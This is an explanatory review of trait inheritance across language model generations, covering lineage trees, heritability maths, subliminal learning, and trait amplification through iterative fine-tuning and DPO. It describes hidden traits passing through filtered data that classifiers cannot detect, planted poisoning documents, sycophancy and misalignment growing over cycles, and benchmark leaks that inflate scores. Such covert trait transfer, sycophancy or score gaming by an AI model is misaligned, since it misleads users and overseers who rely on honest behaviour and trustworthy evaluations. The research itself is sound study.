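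Laufer and colleagues also found that siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent) resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. Random copying errors would make them resemble the parent more. If every child changed a random tenth of its parent's traits, it would share 90% of its traits with the parent but only about 81% with a sibling. The siblings must therefore tend to change in the same direction.

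The individual traits confirm this. About 15% of 320,065 recorded children had a different licence from their parent, and 84% of those changes followed a single ordering of licences, broadly from restrictive commercial to permissive. The listed task changed in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes followed a single ordering of tasks. Compared with their parents, children also listed fewer languages, shifted towards English and had documentation about half as long.

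Laufer and colleagues suggest that markets and developers' habits push models in these directions. This can happen without selection between lineages. If everyone who fine-tunes a model writes less documentation than its original maker did, short documentation becomes common even if models with short documentation have no more descendants than others.

These trees also give little evidence about behaviour. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) reports that children on Hugging Face keep 98.2% of their parents' configuration keys on average. But a key is the name of a setting, whose value may have changed, and many children are compressed copies made to run on cheaper hardware. Laufer and colleagues excluded compressed copies from their comparison of relatives. They could use only recorded links, so two sizes of the same Qwen model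 count as separate families. Such trees miss inheritance through a shared recipe, the kind most likely to connect one pretraining run with the next.

Other researchers reconstruct family trees from what models write. *PhyloLM* (2024) compares the tokens that models produce in the same contexts, much as geneticists compare variants of the same gene, and recovers known families such as Llama and Qwen. *LLM DNA* (2025) builds its tree from differences in the models' behaviour. The tree generally matches the order in which models appeared, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, even though the method doesn't use release dates. Some resemblance in behaviour therefore persists from one major version to the next. *LLM DNA* also finds larger changes between successive Qwen and Gemma models than between successive Llama models.

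The cause of that resemblance is harder to establish. Two models may write alike because one was derived from the other or because both were trained on the same text. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that PhyloLM's tree has no root and places every model at the tip of a branch, so it can't show which model descends from which.

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) examines inheritance one ability at a time, predicting a model's score on each benchmark by averaging the scores of its close relatives. For 18 test models derived from Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.61 on MuSR (multi-step reasoning), 0.43 on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 0.18 on IFEval (instruction following). The researchers conclude that fine-tuning changes instruction following a great deal but leaves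 specialised knowledge and complex reasoning closer to the parent's.

If that is right, models probably inherit stylistic habits less reliably than knowledge. But 18 models are too few to be sure. By the usual formula, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.20 to 0.84 for MuSR and from −0.32 to 0.59 for IFEval. When Tamura and colleagues tested 200 models from many families, the correlations for the two benchmarks were almost the same, at 0.38 and 0.37.

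### Estimating heritability

Biologists often estimate heritability by plotting offspring against parents. For language models, each point on the plot would be one parent and its successor, with the parent's trait *x* on the horizontal axis and the successor's trait *y* on the vertical axis. Heritability is the slope of the line that fits the points best:

b = Cov(*x*, *y*) / Var(*x*) = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / Σ(*x* − x̄)²,

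where x̄ and ȳ are the averages for parents and successors. With a slope of 1, successors keep the full difference between their parents. With a slope of 0, they keep none of it.

Suppose researchers give five lineages the same maths questions and count the answers that show the steps. The figures are invented.

| Lineage | Parent | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 45% |
| C | 40% | 50% |
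| D | 50% | 60% |
| E | 60% | 55% |

The parents average 50% and the successors 56%. The numerator sums to 800 and the denominator to 2,000, so the slope is 0.4. A1 led B1 by 60 points, so the line predicts that A2 will lead B2 by 24. If developers' choices raised the average among the parents they kept by 10 points, the successors' average would be 4 points higher. The rise from 50% to 56% doesn't affect the slope. It could reflect a change that every developer made at the same time, like the shared drift in the Hugging Face trees.

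Tamura and colleagues' study reports correlations, but the effect of selection depends on the slope relating successors' traits to their parents' traits. If successors kept exactly a tenth of every difference between their parents, the correlation would be 1, but the slope would be only 0.1 and selection on the parents would have little effect.

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a verbal habit by the share of responses in which it occurs. To compare a parent model with its successor, researchers would need to give both the same prompts under the same settings. They would also need to record the date, because a company can replace a model without changing its name. Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro in this way in September 2026, three days after releasing it, to reduce repetition.

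Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements for the newest models. One exception is Anthropic's audit of sycophancy, which covers excessive praise, agreement and apology. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60. These scores show how one lineage changed, but estimating a slope requires several lineages measured in the same way. Random error in the parents' measurements also flattens the estimated slope. If it makes up half of the measured variation between parents, the estimate will be half the true slope.

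### How a shared developer or shared data inflates the estimate

A steep slope doesn't prove that the parents caused their successors' habits. In a hypothetical example, two companies have three lineages each. The first tells its raters to prefer worked solutions. Its parent models show the steps in 70%, 80% and 90% of answers, and all three successors do so in 75%. The second company tells its raters to prefer short answers. Its parents show the steps in 10%, 20% and 30% of answers, and all three successors do so in 25%. Within each company the slope is zero, because a parent's habit makes no difference to its successor's. But if researchers pool the six lineages, the slope is 0.78.

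The rating instructions count as inheritance only if the choice between models also changes which instructions are used. If one company's models replace the other's, its instructions replace the other's too, and the habit of showing the steps spreads as part of the recipe. But if a company picks among its own three lineages and would give its raters the same instructions whichever it picked, the choice doesn't affect how often later models show the steps.

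Shared data can mislead in the same way. Suppose A's developer trains both A1 and A2 on its own collection of worked solutions written by people. Both models will tend to show the steps, even if A1 passed nothing on to A2. But if text that every developer uses makes all successors show the steps more often by the same amount, it raises the whole line without making it steeper.

Biologists separate the effects of parentage from those of surroundings by moving eggs or young animals to other nests. A developer could test the effect of saved answers in a similar way by training the successor twice, using A1's answers in one run and B1's in the other. The starting weights, raters and other data would stay the same. Suppose A1 shows the steps in 80% of answers and B1 in 20%, and their successors do so in 62% and 50%. The 60-point difference between the parents would then have produced a 12-point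 difference between the successors, so the slope through reused answers alone would be 0.2. The developer would need to repeat both runs with several random seeds to rule out chance.

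## Inheritance through text written by earlier models

If A's developer starts A2 from new random weights, changes the recipe and discards A1's saved answers, A2 can pick up A1's habits only from A1's text on the web. Where that text contains worked solutions, A2 can learn to write them by ordinary imitation. It might also pick up traits that the text doesn't mention, through the subliminal transfer seen in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. In both cases, A1's text competes with everything else in the crawl, including text by people and rival models.

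### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) identified this effect and called it subliminal learning. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment, which has four steps:

1. Researchers give a model a trait, such as a love of owls, through fine-tuning or a system prompt. This model is the teacher.
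2. The teacher does an unrelated task, such as continuing a list of numbers.
3. A filter removes any output that refers to the trait or breaks the required format.
4. Researchers fine-tune a student, usually a fresh copy of the model the teacher came from, on the remaining output.

A control student trains on output from the same model without the trait. Both students then answer neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

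In one comparison using the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Yet the training data looked almost normal, and a classifier trained to separate the numbers of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones did barely better than guessing. The effect also varied by trait and model. Students of teachers that favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and another model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect.

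Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers required the teacher and student to share a base model, the pretrained network from which both start. They also gave a mathematical reason, which is easiest to see in a simplified case. Let Δ be the small change in weights that turned the base model into the teacher. On a given set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. If training reduces the squared difference, the student's first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. Multiplying this step by Δ gives

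Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0,

so the step never points away from the teacher, even if the prompts have nothing to do with the trait. The argument fails for a student with different starting weights, because the same change Δ would have a different effect on its behaviour.

### The dispute over LoRA

Many of these experiments used LoRA, a cheap method of fine-tuning that trains only a small adapter. It changes each weight matrix W₀ to

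W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices and α scales their effect. The rank *r* limits the number of independent directions in which the adapter can change the matrix. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks, peaking at rank 8 for a love of cats and rank 64 for a love of eagles. Transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA settings.

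Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) at every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, transfer no longer peaked at the middle ranks and fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

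With 500,000 different sequences, however, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly. High-rank students acquired less of the preference from forty passes through 10,000 sequences than from two passes through 25,800. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorise a few examples individually, but that with many examples, adopting the teacher's general tendencies becomes simpler.

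Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA, although LoRA reduces the amount of text needed. For each setting, Feng and colleagues reported results from the learning rate that gave the most transfer, so an ordinary training run may produce less than they found.

Their reply also doesn't address a finding by Nief and colleagues that the trait often appears only when the student is tested with the same system prompt it was trained with. One student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers named wolves in 50.4% of answers under its training prompt, but in only 12.9% under an empty prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt for training and testing, so they did not test the effect of changing it. This matters for text on the web, which usually appears without the system prompt used to generate it.

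### Transfer to a new base model

A2 comes from a new pretraining run, so it doesn't share a base model with A1. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), number sequences did not transfer animal preferences between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher that preferred dogs named dogs in 5.2% of answers, down from 10.1% before training. Such shifts need not come from the teacher's preference. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on data from a teacher with no preference can also change these rates, and that a trait can rise and then fall during training.

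A skill can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that had learned to count letters answered unrelated instructions. A student with the same base model trained on those answers, and in the best case its letter-counting accuracy rose from about 27% to 59.8%. A student from another model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find transfer between different base models, but it was much weaker. They fine-tuned small Pythia and OLMo models on number sequences and varied what the teacher and student had in common. For each pairing, they counted the students that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was. The table gives the share of such students and how far a typical one exceeded its own control.

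| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
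| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

A1 and A2 most resemble the pairs with different starting weights and different text. The medians exclude every student that failed to beat the controls, so the average effect in those pairs is even smaller. Some of the strongest transfers between Pythia models also required such long training that the students became worse at ordinary text.

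If subliminal learning worked only between related models, A1's text would influence A2 more than it influenced B2, and A1's hidden traits would tend to pass to later models in its own lineage. There is little reason to expect this from the results in the table, where sharing starting weights helped the Pythia students but not the OLMo ones. A developer that changes the size of its model also can't reuse the old starting weights.

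Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer by training students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But web pages contain only the tokens a model chose, so only a developer that can still run the old model can use this method.

Traits may pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers, because a student model can learn from the meaning of a text without sharing weights with its teacher. Feng and colleagues describe work in which teacher models with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions, and a filter removed visible references to what they favoured. Students with other base models still acquired the preference. Later investigators found subtle traces of it that people and language models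 could often spot by reading the answers.

### Transfer to related traits

A student may also inherit a neighbouring trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities and measured the change in students' preferences for all 30 options in the same category. Their measure was

SL(z, z′) = average over questions of log [p_after(z′) / p_before(z′)],

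where *z* is the teacher's preference and *z′* is the answer whose probability they checked. A teacher that preferred emerald, for instance, could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other option gained more than the teacher's own. In 508 of them, an option from the same group as the teacher's, such as a similar colour, did so.

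All these students shared a base model with their teachers, so the results don't show whether the same blurring occurs across pretraining runs. If it does, a study that tracks only one exact habit could underestimate what successors inherit. For example, A1's worked solutions might make A2 write longer explanations in general. A2's web text would then differ from A1's and might affect the next generation differently.

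### Repeated training on a model's own text

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested what happens to a trait over many rounds of copying. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They worked with seven traits:

- bliss, a mystical and effusive tone
- misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour
- hopelessness
- superstitious faith in luck
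- sycophancy
- pessimism about Nvidia shares
- misanthropy

The experiment began with a model fine-tuned on text that displayed one of the traits. That model wrote the training text for a fresh copy of the original model, which wrote the text for the next copy, and so on, so only text passed from one cycle to the next. In one version, chat models answered questions about personal dilemmas. In another, pretrained models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 32 billion weights, wrote free-form documents more like web pages.

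The language model GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each answer displayed the trait, from 1 to 100. Roe and colleagues counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score was at least 15 points above the first trained model's. This happened in 12 of the 270 trials with documents, and in the rest, traits mostly persisted or faded. When each cycle used 250 or 1,000 examples, bliss stayed at roughly the same level, and in a longer test it lasted at least 20 cycles.

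The few increases in the chat version were fragile. Faith in luck grew when the model was first trained on 24 examples of it and each cycle used 30 or 40 more. With 26 starting examples, it almost vanished by the sixth cycle. When the researchers repeated successful runs from the same first trained model with new random seeds, the increase recurred in none of ten attempts for luck and five of ten for sycophancy. When they also retrained that first model, neither increase recurred.

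Amplified models also tended to write worse. One model whose amplified trait was belief in luck ended up producing almost nothing but emojis. A developer choosing checkpoints by benchmark score would probably reject such a model, which limits how far an exaggerated trait could spread.

Choices between lineages can still make a trait more common if it persists without being amplified. The experiments with chat answers and documents suggest that text alone can sometimes preserve a trait well enough for this. Their results are also consistent with the slow fading over ten rounds reported in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*.

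The conditions in both versions were unusually favourable to inheritance, because every training set contained only the previous model's text. Every cycle also began from the same pretrained model, so all of them belong to one generation. But the training sets were tiny by commercial standards, and Roe and colleagues say their findings may not extend to full pretraining.

### Continual preference training

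Roe and colleagues found that traits did grow reliably under one kind of training, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In each cycle, the latest model wrote the preferred answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones. Training then continued from the latest weights. In some runs, the trait rose until it reached an extreme.

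Plain copying trains a model toward the previous model's level of the trait and can fall short of it. This form of DPO instead rewards whatever distinguishes the latest model from the original, and it adds each new change to weights that already contain the earlier ones. Restarting from the original weights in every cycle removed most of the growth. The only exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and there the trait stopped growing after the second cycle.

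The amplified models stayed fairly coherent, although their sentences became shorter. Roe and colleagues consider this the most worrying case because a model can become more biased and still appear to work. Users might provide the preference signal if they consistently favour flattering answers and the developer keeps updating the same model on their feedback.

In the same way, A1 could show its steps more and more often if users like seeing them. This growth depends on keeping the weights and on a preference for the trait itself, not on any effect on later training text. A new pretraining run would interrupt it unless the developer carried over the saved answers or the reward signal, as OpenAI did in the goblin case.

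### Blending with other text

A web crawl mixes A1's text with text from other models and from people, and A2 learns from the mixture. Gilestro compares training on averaged output to blending inheritance, the pre-Mendelian idea that offspring are an average of their parents. Fleeming Jenkin used this idea to argue against Darwin. He reasoned that if every cross with an ordinary partner halves the effect of a rare favourable variant, the effect will almost vanish within a few generations, before selection can establish the variant.

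Suppose A1 shows the steps in 80% of its maths answers and other writers never do. Each later A model learns from maths text written half by its predecessor and half by those other writers, and it copies the mixture exactly. A2 then shows the steps in 40% of its answers, A3 in 20%, A4 in 10% and A5 in 5%.

More generally, let *w* be the share of the training text that comes from a model's own predecessor, *x* how often that predecessor shows the steps, and *y* how often they appear in the rest of the text. The successor's rate is

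x′ = w·x + (1 − w)·y.

If two lineages have the same *w* and *y*, the gap between their successors is *w* times the gap between their parents. The heritability of the habit through this text is therefore *w*, or 0.5 in the example.

For a public crawl that every developer uses, *w* is zero, because neither lineage trains on extra text of its own. Suppose A1 and B1 each wrote half of the maths text in the crawl, and B1 never shows the steps. A2 and B2 would then both show them in 40% of answers. The habit would be as common on average as before, but the two successors would no longer differ in it, so a developer's choice between them could not select for it.

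The habit can still differ between lineages if each developer trains on its own model's saved answers, or if their filters keep different parts of the same crawl. Gilestro also notes that Jenkin's arithmetic fails even under blending if mutation keeps producing the favourable variant. Raters who prefer worked solutions would similarly keep producing the habit.

Mendel's discovery that a gene passes on whole or not at all answered Jenkin. Stored text partly resembles genes. A web page either shows the steps or it doesn't, even though a model trained on many such pages shows them only some of the time. If 5% of the maths pages in a crawl contain worked solutions, a filter that keeps only those pages restores the habit to full strength. Gilestro's simulations include a similar method, which keeps each ability at the level of the parent that has it most strongly. The method requires a way to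 identify that parent, but every additional parent then helps to preserve rare abilities.

Pooling also does less harm to rare items than the halving suggests. For example, only one of ten parent models might produce a certain kind of proof, in 1% of its texts. A child that learns from ten texts by one randomly chosen parent then has a 0.96% chance of seeing the proof. If the ten texts come from a mixture of all the parents, the chance is 1.00%. The mixture is ten times more likely than a single parent to include the proof, but the proof is ten times rarer in it, so the two effects nearly cancel. Gilestro proves that they cancel in general for sufficiently rare items. If the parent produced the proof in half of its texts, the chance would be about 10% with one parent and 40% with the mixture, so pooling would make the proof less likely to disappear.

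### Number of copies or share of the text

Under blending, a trait's strength depends on its share of the training text. But Gilestro cites experiments in which about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. The larger models trained on up to twenty times as much data, so the documents' share of the text was as little as a twentieth of their share in the smallest model, but their effect did not shrink in proportion.

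Gilestro connects this result with a formula for how real data preserve rare knowledge. If a fraction *p* of real documents contain some rare item, the chance of finding it at least once among *m* of them is about

1 − e^(−mp).

If an item appears in one document in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 documents has a 63% chance of including it at least once, and a sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance. The amount of other text in the training set doesn't affect these chances. In the same mathematical model, adding *m* real samples in each generation preserves about 2m/(2m + 1) of the diversity of real data, as long as real samples are a small minority of the training set. One sample per generation preserves about two-thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95%, regardless of the amount of model-written text.

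Gilestro treats the 250 documents and these formulas as examples of one rule, that the number of copies matters rather than their share of the total. But the formulas describe whether an item is present or how much variety survives, and a real network may need many copies to learn a behaviour.

The pretraining loss L(θ) helps to show when number matters and when share does. If the network is flexible enough to fit the data, the loss is lowest when

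p_θ(*v* | *c*) = D(*c*, *v*) / Σ_u D(*c*, *u*),

where the sum covers every token *u* that follows the context *c* in the training text. Only text with the same context counts towards the share. Adding a billion pages about cooking leaves the right-hand side unchanged for a maths question.

Suppose A1 coins a name for a proof method and 250 web pages use it. No other page uses that name, so a later model's training data contains no conflicting uses. As long as 250 copies are enough for the model to learn the name, the size of the rest of the crawl makes little difference. But if A1 contributes 250 worked solutions to a crawl with a million answers to similar maths questions, they make up only 0.025% of the relevant text, and training on that crawl would barely change how often A2 shows its steps.

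The boundary is gradual, because networks apply what they learn in one context to similar ones. The 250 poisoned documents are also a poor guide to accidental habits, because people planted them to install a particular behaviour. Text that merely reflects a model's habits is likely to be less consistent.

Old pages can stay online for years, so the number of A1's worked solutions may hold steady from crawl to crawl while their share falls. A smaller share would have little effect on whether later models learn a coined name, but it would make them less likely to learn a general habit such as showing the steps. A1 could pass on that habit through the public web only if it supplied a large part of the maths answers there or if developers' filters favoured its pages.

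## How a model's text could change its successor's score

A1's worked solutions can raise A2's score only if they move from private chats into A2's training text and then help A2 answer the test questions. Researchers have measured several of these steps, but mostly for machine-written text in general rather than for one model's text.

### From the chat window to the web

Most of A1's answers probably reach only the person who asked. Nobody outside the developer can count the answers, and the share that users publish is unknown. Users also edit what they post. For example, a student who pastes only the final result into a forum leaves out the habit in question.

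The best measurements come from sampling web pages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web crawls that many developers train on. They estimate that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share was near zero before 2022. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

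The share varies widely across the web. It was 29.5% on .com sites but 6.1% on .edu sites, and 32.8% on English-only pages compared with 17.0% on pages without English. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) collects earlier estimates for single sites, which range from over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles to roughly 40% of news contributions on Medium and Quora. A1's solutions are therefore probably more common on commercial forums than in university lecture notes.

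These figures depend on detectors that make mistakes. If *p* is the true share of machine-written pages, *s* the chance that a detector flags such a page and *e* the chance that it flags a human one, then the share of pages it flags is *f* = *sp* + *e*(1 − *p*), so

p = (f − e) / (s − e).

For example, if *s* is 72%, *e* is 4.5% and the detector flags 27% of pages, the true share is about 33%. Visokay and colleagues used a version of this correction with two detectors and separate error rates for different kinds of page. Their main detector caught about 72% of machine-written text in English on one benchmark, but only 36% in other languages. To measure false alarms, they ran it on crawls from before 2022, where nearly every flag had to be a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual ones.

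The narrow interval doesn't cover every source of error. Much of the benchmark text came from 2023 models, and the detectors may miss more of what newer models write. The detectors also tend to miss the same texts as one another, which pushes the estimate down. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (Voznyuk and Grabovoy, 2026) found that changing only the line breaks in machine-written scientific abstracts made a public detector reverse 20% to 27% of its correct decisions. Accuracy on a benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on web pages with other layouts.

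The estimates also don't show which model wrote a page. If A1 had written a fifth of the machine-written pages, its text would be on about 5% of all pages, but its share of the maths pages could be much higher or lower.

### From the web into the training set

A developer can use a page only after a crawler has reached it. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4, an older web corpus, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. They also note that operators of commercial crawlers don't disclose which pages they fetch or store, so outsiders rely on Common Crawl. Of the pages Common Crawl captured between 2019 and 2026, 58% had at least 500 characters of main text, the minimum Visokay and colleagues required. A page with only a result would often fall short of that minimum, more often than one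 with a worked solution.

Filters then remove most of what is left. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens built from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Its educational subset, FineWeb-Edu, has 1.3 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A small classifier selects the subset by scoring each page's educational value, usually between 0 and 5.

Explanatory text written by a model may pass such filters more easily. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. They scored both versions with three quality classifiers. The average score rose from about 1.2 to between 1.5 and 1.6, and with a cutoff of 3, between 5% and 7% of documents went from rejected to accepted. FineWeb-Edu's filter keeps under a tenth of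 its input, so this is a large change, although the FineWeb-Edu figure counts tokens rather than documents. The rewriting changed both the style and the author, so the higher scores may come from the encyclopaedic structure rather than from anything peculiar to machine-written prose.

Filters are more likely to remove model text when it is repetitive. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran human-written and machine-written YouTube comments through a series of filters like those used for pretraining data. The filters kept the most comments from people and from groups of models in which each model wrote about a different aspect of the video. Comments by a single model were less varied, and fewer passed. If A1 solves every equation with the same phrases, a filter for near-duplicates could delete many of its solutions.

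Such filters also don't check whether the content is correct. Zhang and colleagues found that a public code filter passed deliberately faulty code almost as often as ordinary code, so A1's wrong solutions may survive as easily as its correct ones.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users post one in a thousand of A1's solutions, crawlers collect half of those, and the filter keeps 15% of the ones that show their steps. About one in 13,000 solutions with steps then reaches A2's training set. If the filter kept only 9% of bare results, about one in 22,000 of those would reach it. Showing the steps would then affect how much of A1's text enters A2's training set, as well as what that text contains.

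Developers can also give some kinds of text extra weight. The pipeline behind A.X K2, a model from the Korean developer SKT, includes "domain-aware mixture and upsampling", according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Maths pages, for example, can therefore make up a larger share of the training data than they do of the web.

### Three ways the text could raise the score

A2 might learn a skill from A1's solutions, but only if they contain something that the rest of A2's data lacks. They could, because A1 may have learned some of its maths ability through reinforcement learning on problems with checked answers, and its solutions would put that ability into writing. If A1 only repeats what it read in the previous crawl, A2 can learn the same thing from the original pages.

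*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) makes this condition precise with a mathematical model in which each developer trains on private data and a common pool of text from all the models. In a simple case with two developers, only the first has private data about a certain skill. Its model starts with an error of 0 on that skill, and the second developer's model starts with an error of 1. If each model writes half the pool, the pool's average error is 0.5, and so is the error of the second developer's next model. If the first developer relies on the pool for half of its training on the skill, its error rises from 0 to 0.25. Both errors then shrink by a quarter in each generation. The pool thus helps the model that lacked the skill, but temporarily worsens the model that already had it.

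Experiments show small gains from model-written examples. Tripto and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise emotions in comments and tested it on comments by people. On F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.64 after training on human comments, 0.63 after training on one model's comments and 0.66 after training on human comments supplemented with machine-written ones. The 0.02 gain may come partly from having more examples. *Beyond Owls* reports a much larger gain in letter counting, but only when the models shared a base model, which A1 and A2 do not.

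A2 could also score higher because the text resembles the test. Suppose a program marks maths answers by reading the last line. A2 may have been trained on so many complete solutions that it reliably puts the result there, and it would then score higher without being any better at maths. The same training would help less on a multiple-choice test in which a program compares the probabilities A2 gives to the listed answers.

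Such an effect may be large. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on Chatbot Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on a related benchmark, although the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from familiarity with the test's style and how much from better answers. To find out which explains A2's score, a developer could take the versions of A2 trained with and without A1's solutions and briefly train both on the same examples of the test's format. Any lead should then shrink if it came from familiarity with the format, but not if it came from mathematical skill.

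Finally, A1's text could contain the test questions themselves. People try out new models on well-known benchmark questions and may post the answers. If a fraction *q* of the questions leaks into A2's training set, and A2 answers a leaked question correctly with probability *m* instead of *a*, its score rises by

q(m − a).

If 5% of the questions are leaked, *m* is 95% and *a* is 70%, the score rises by 1.25 points. That is less than the random variation of up to 2 points that Magnusson and colleagues found between runs of some recipes, but it could still decide a close comparison.

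Developers try to delete such leaks. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) checked a small Turkish model's training documents for runs of 13 consecutive tokens that also occur in the benchmarks. A check like this catches a copied question but can miss an answer in which A1 rewords the problem and then solves it. A habit of showing the steps would make such rewording more common.

A developer who looks only at the score rewards all three effects equally, but they differ in how long they last. Gains from format or leaked questions disappear when the developer replaces the benchmark, as the Olmo team did with much of its suite, whereas a better grasp of maths should also help on the new tests.

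### When the text has no effect or does harm

Text that is judged to be better isn't always more useful. In *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (2026), four language models and six human experts agreed on how to rank four versions of a corpus, but the versions they ranked higher did not improve accuracy when a system looked up passages in the corpus to answer questions. The study tested the content of the text without training a model on it, but the result is a reason not to assume that neat worked solutions would raise A2's score.

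Repeated training on model output can reduce the quality and variety of what models write. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, fine-tuned small models over 20 generations. In each generation after the first, they took a fresh base model, trained it on 4,000 posts from a growing pool, and added 4,000 new posts to the pool, some by the model and some by people. With one set of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when the model supplied a sixteenth of the new posts. The losses grew when it supplied an eighth or a quarter, and levelled off when it supplied about half.

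The losses also depended on the human text in the pool. Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 groups of similar texts and ran the process on each group with two different shares of model output, to find which properties of the human text predicted the losses. Losses in quality and variety were larger when the wording was more varied. They were generally smaller when the text was better written or had a wider range of meanings, though a wider range of meanings had a clear benefit only for quality in the combined data. Losses in quality were also larger when the texts were longer.

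The effect of worked solutions is hard to predict from these results, because the solutions are long but may be well written. The study also used a language model to judge the quality of the posts, so it doesn't show how maths scores would have changed. It may matter more for A1 that human text from one kind of site had little influence on what the models wrote for another kind. If the same is true of model-written text, solutions on forums would mostly affect how A2 writes on forums, and might have little effect on its answers in an exam format.

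Training a model on another model's output can also lose knowledge, as it did in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, where the child learned only from its parent's text. A2's training set contains many other sources, so A1's text would cause such a loss only where it displaced better text on the same subject.

### Models that grade and rewrite the training data

A1 can influence A2's training text even if nobody publishes A1's answers. Developers often use an existing model to choose which web pages to keep, or to rewrite pages. To choose pages, they usually have a large model grade a sample and train a small classifier to predict those grades. They then run the classifier on the whole crawl, because running the large model on every page would be too expensive.

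*Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) summarises how this worked for several well-known corpora and models, including Llama 3. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes another case, and *It's All Training* (2026) presents a recipe that uses only synthetic text.

| Corpus or model | Work done by earlier models |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Llama 2 graded the examples that trained a quality filter |
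| DCLM | Models wrote instruction data that served as examples of good text |
| GneissWeb | Mixtral wrote 190,000 of the 200,000 examples of good text for one filter and graded the other 10,000 |
| A.X K2 | Models filtered web text and wrote new training data |
| *It's All Training* | Models supplied the entire training text |

The Llama lineage has a documented link from one model to its successor. Llama 2's judgements helped determine which text Llama 3 was trained on, whether or not any of Llama 2's own writing was on the web. A preference can also pass from one developer to another. Most of A.X K2's updated English web text comes from Nemotron-CC, another developer's corpus, which also relies on quality classifiers.

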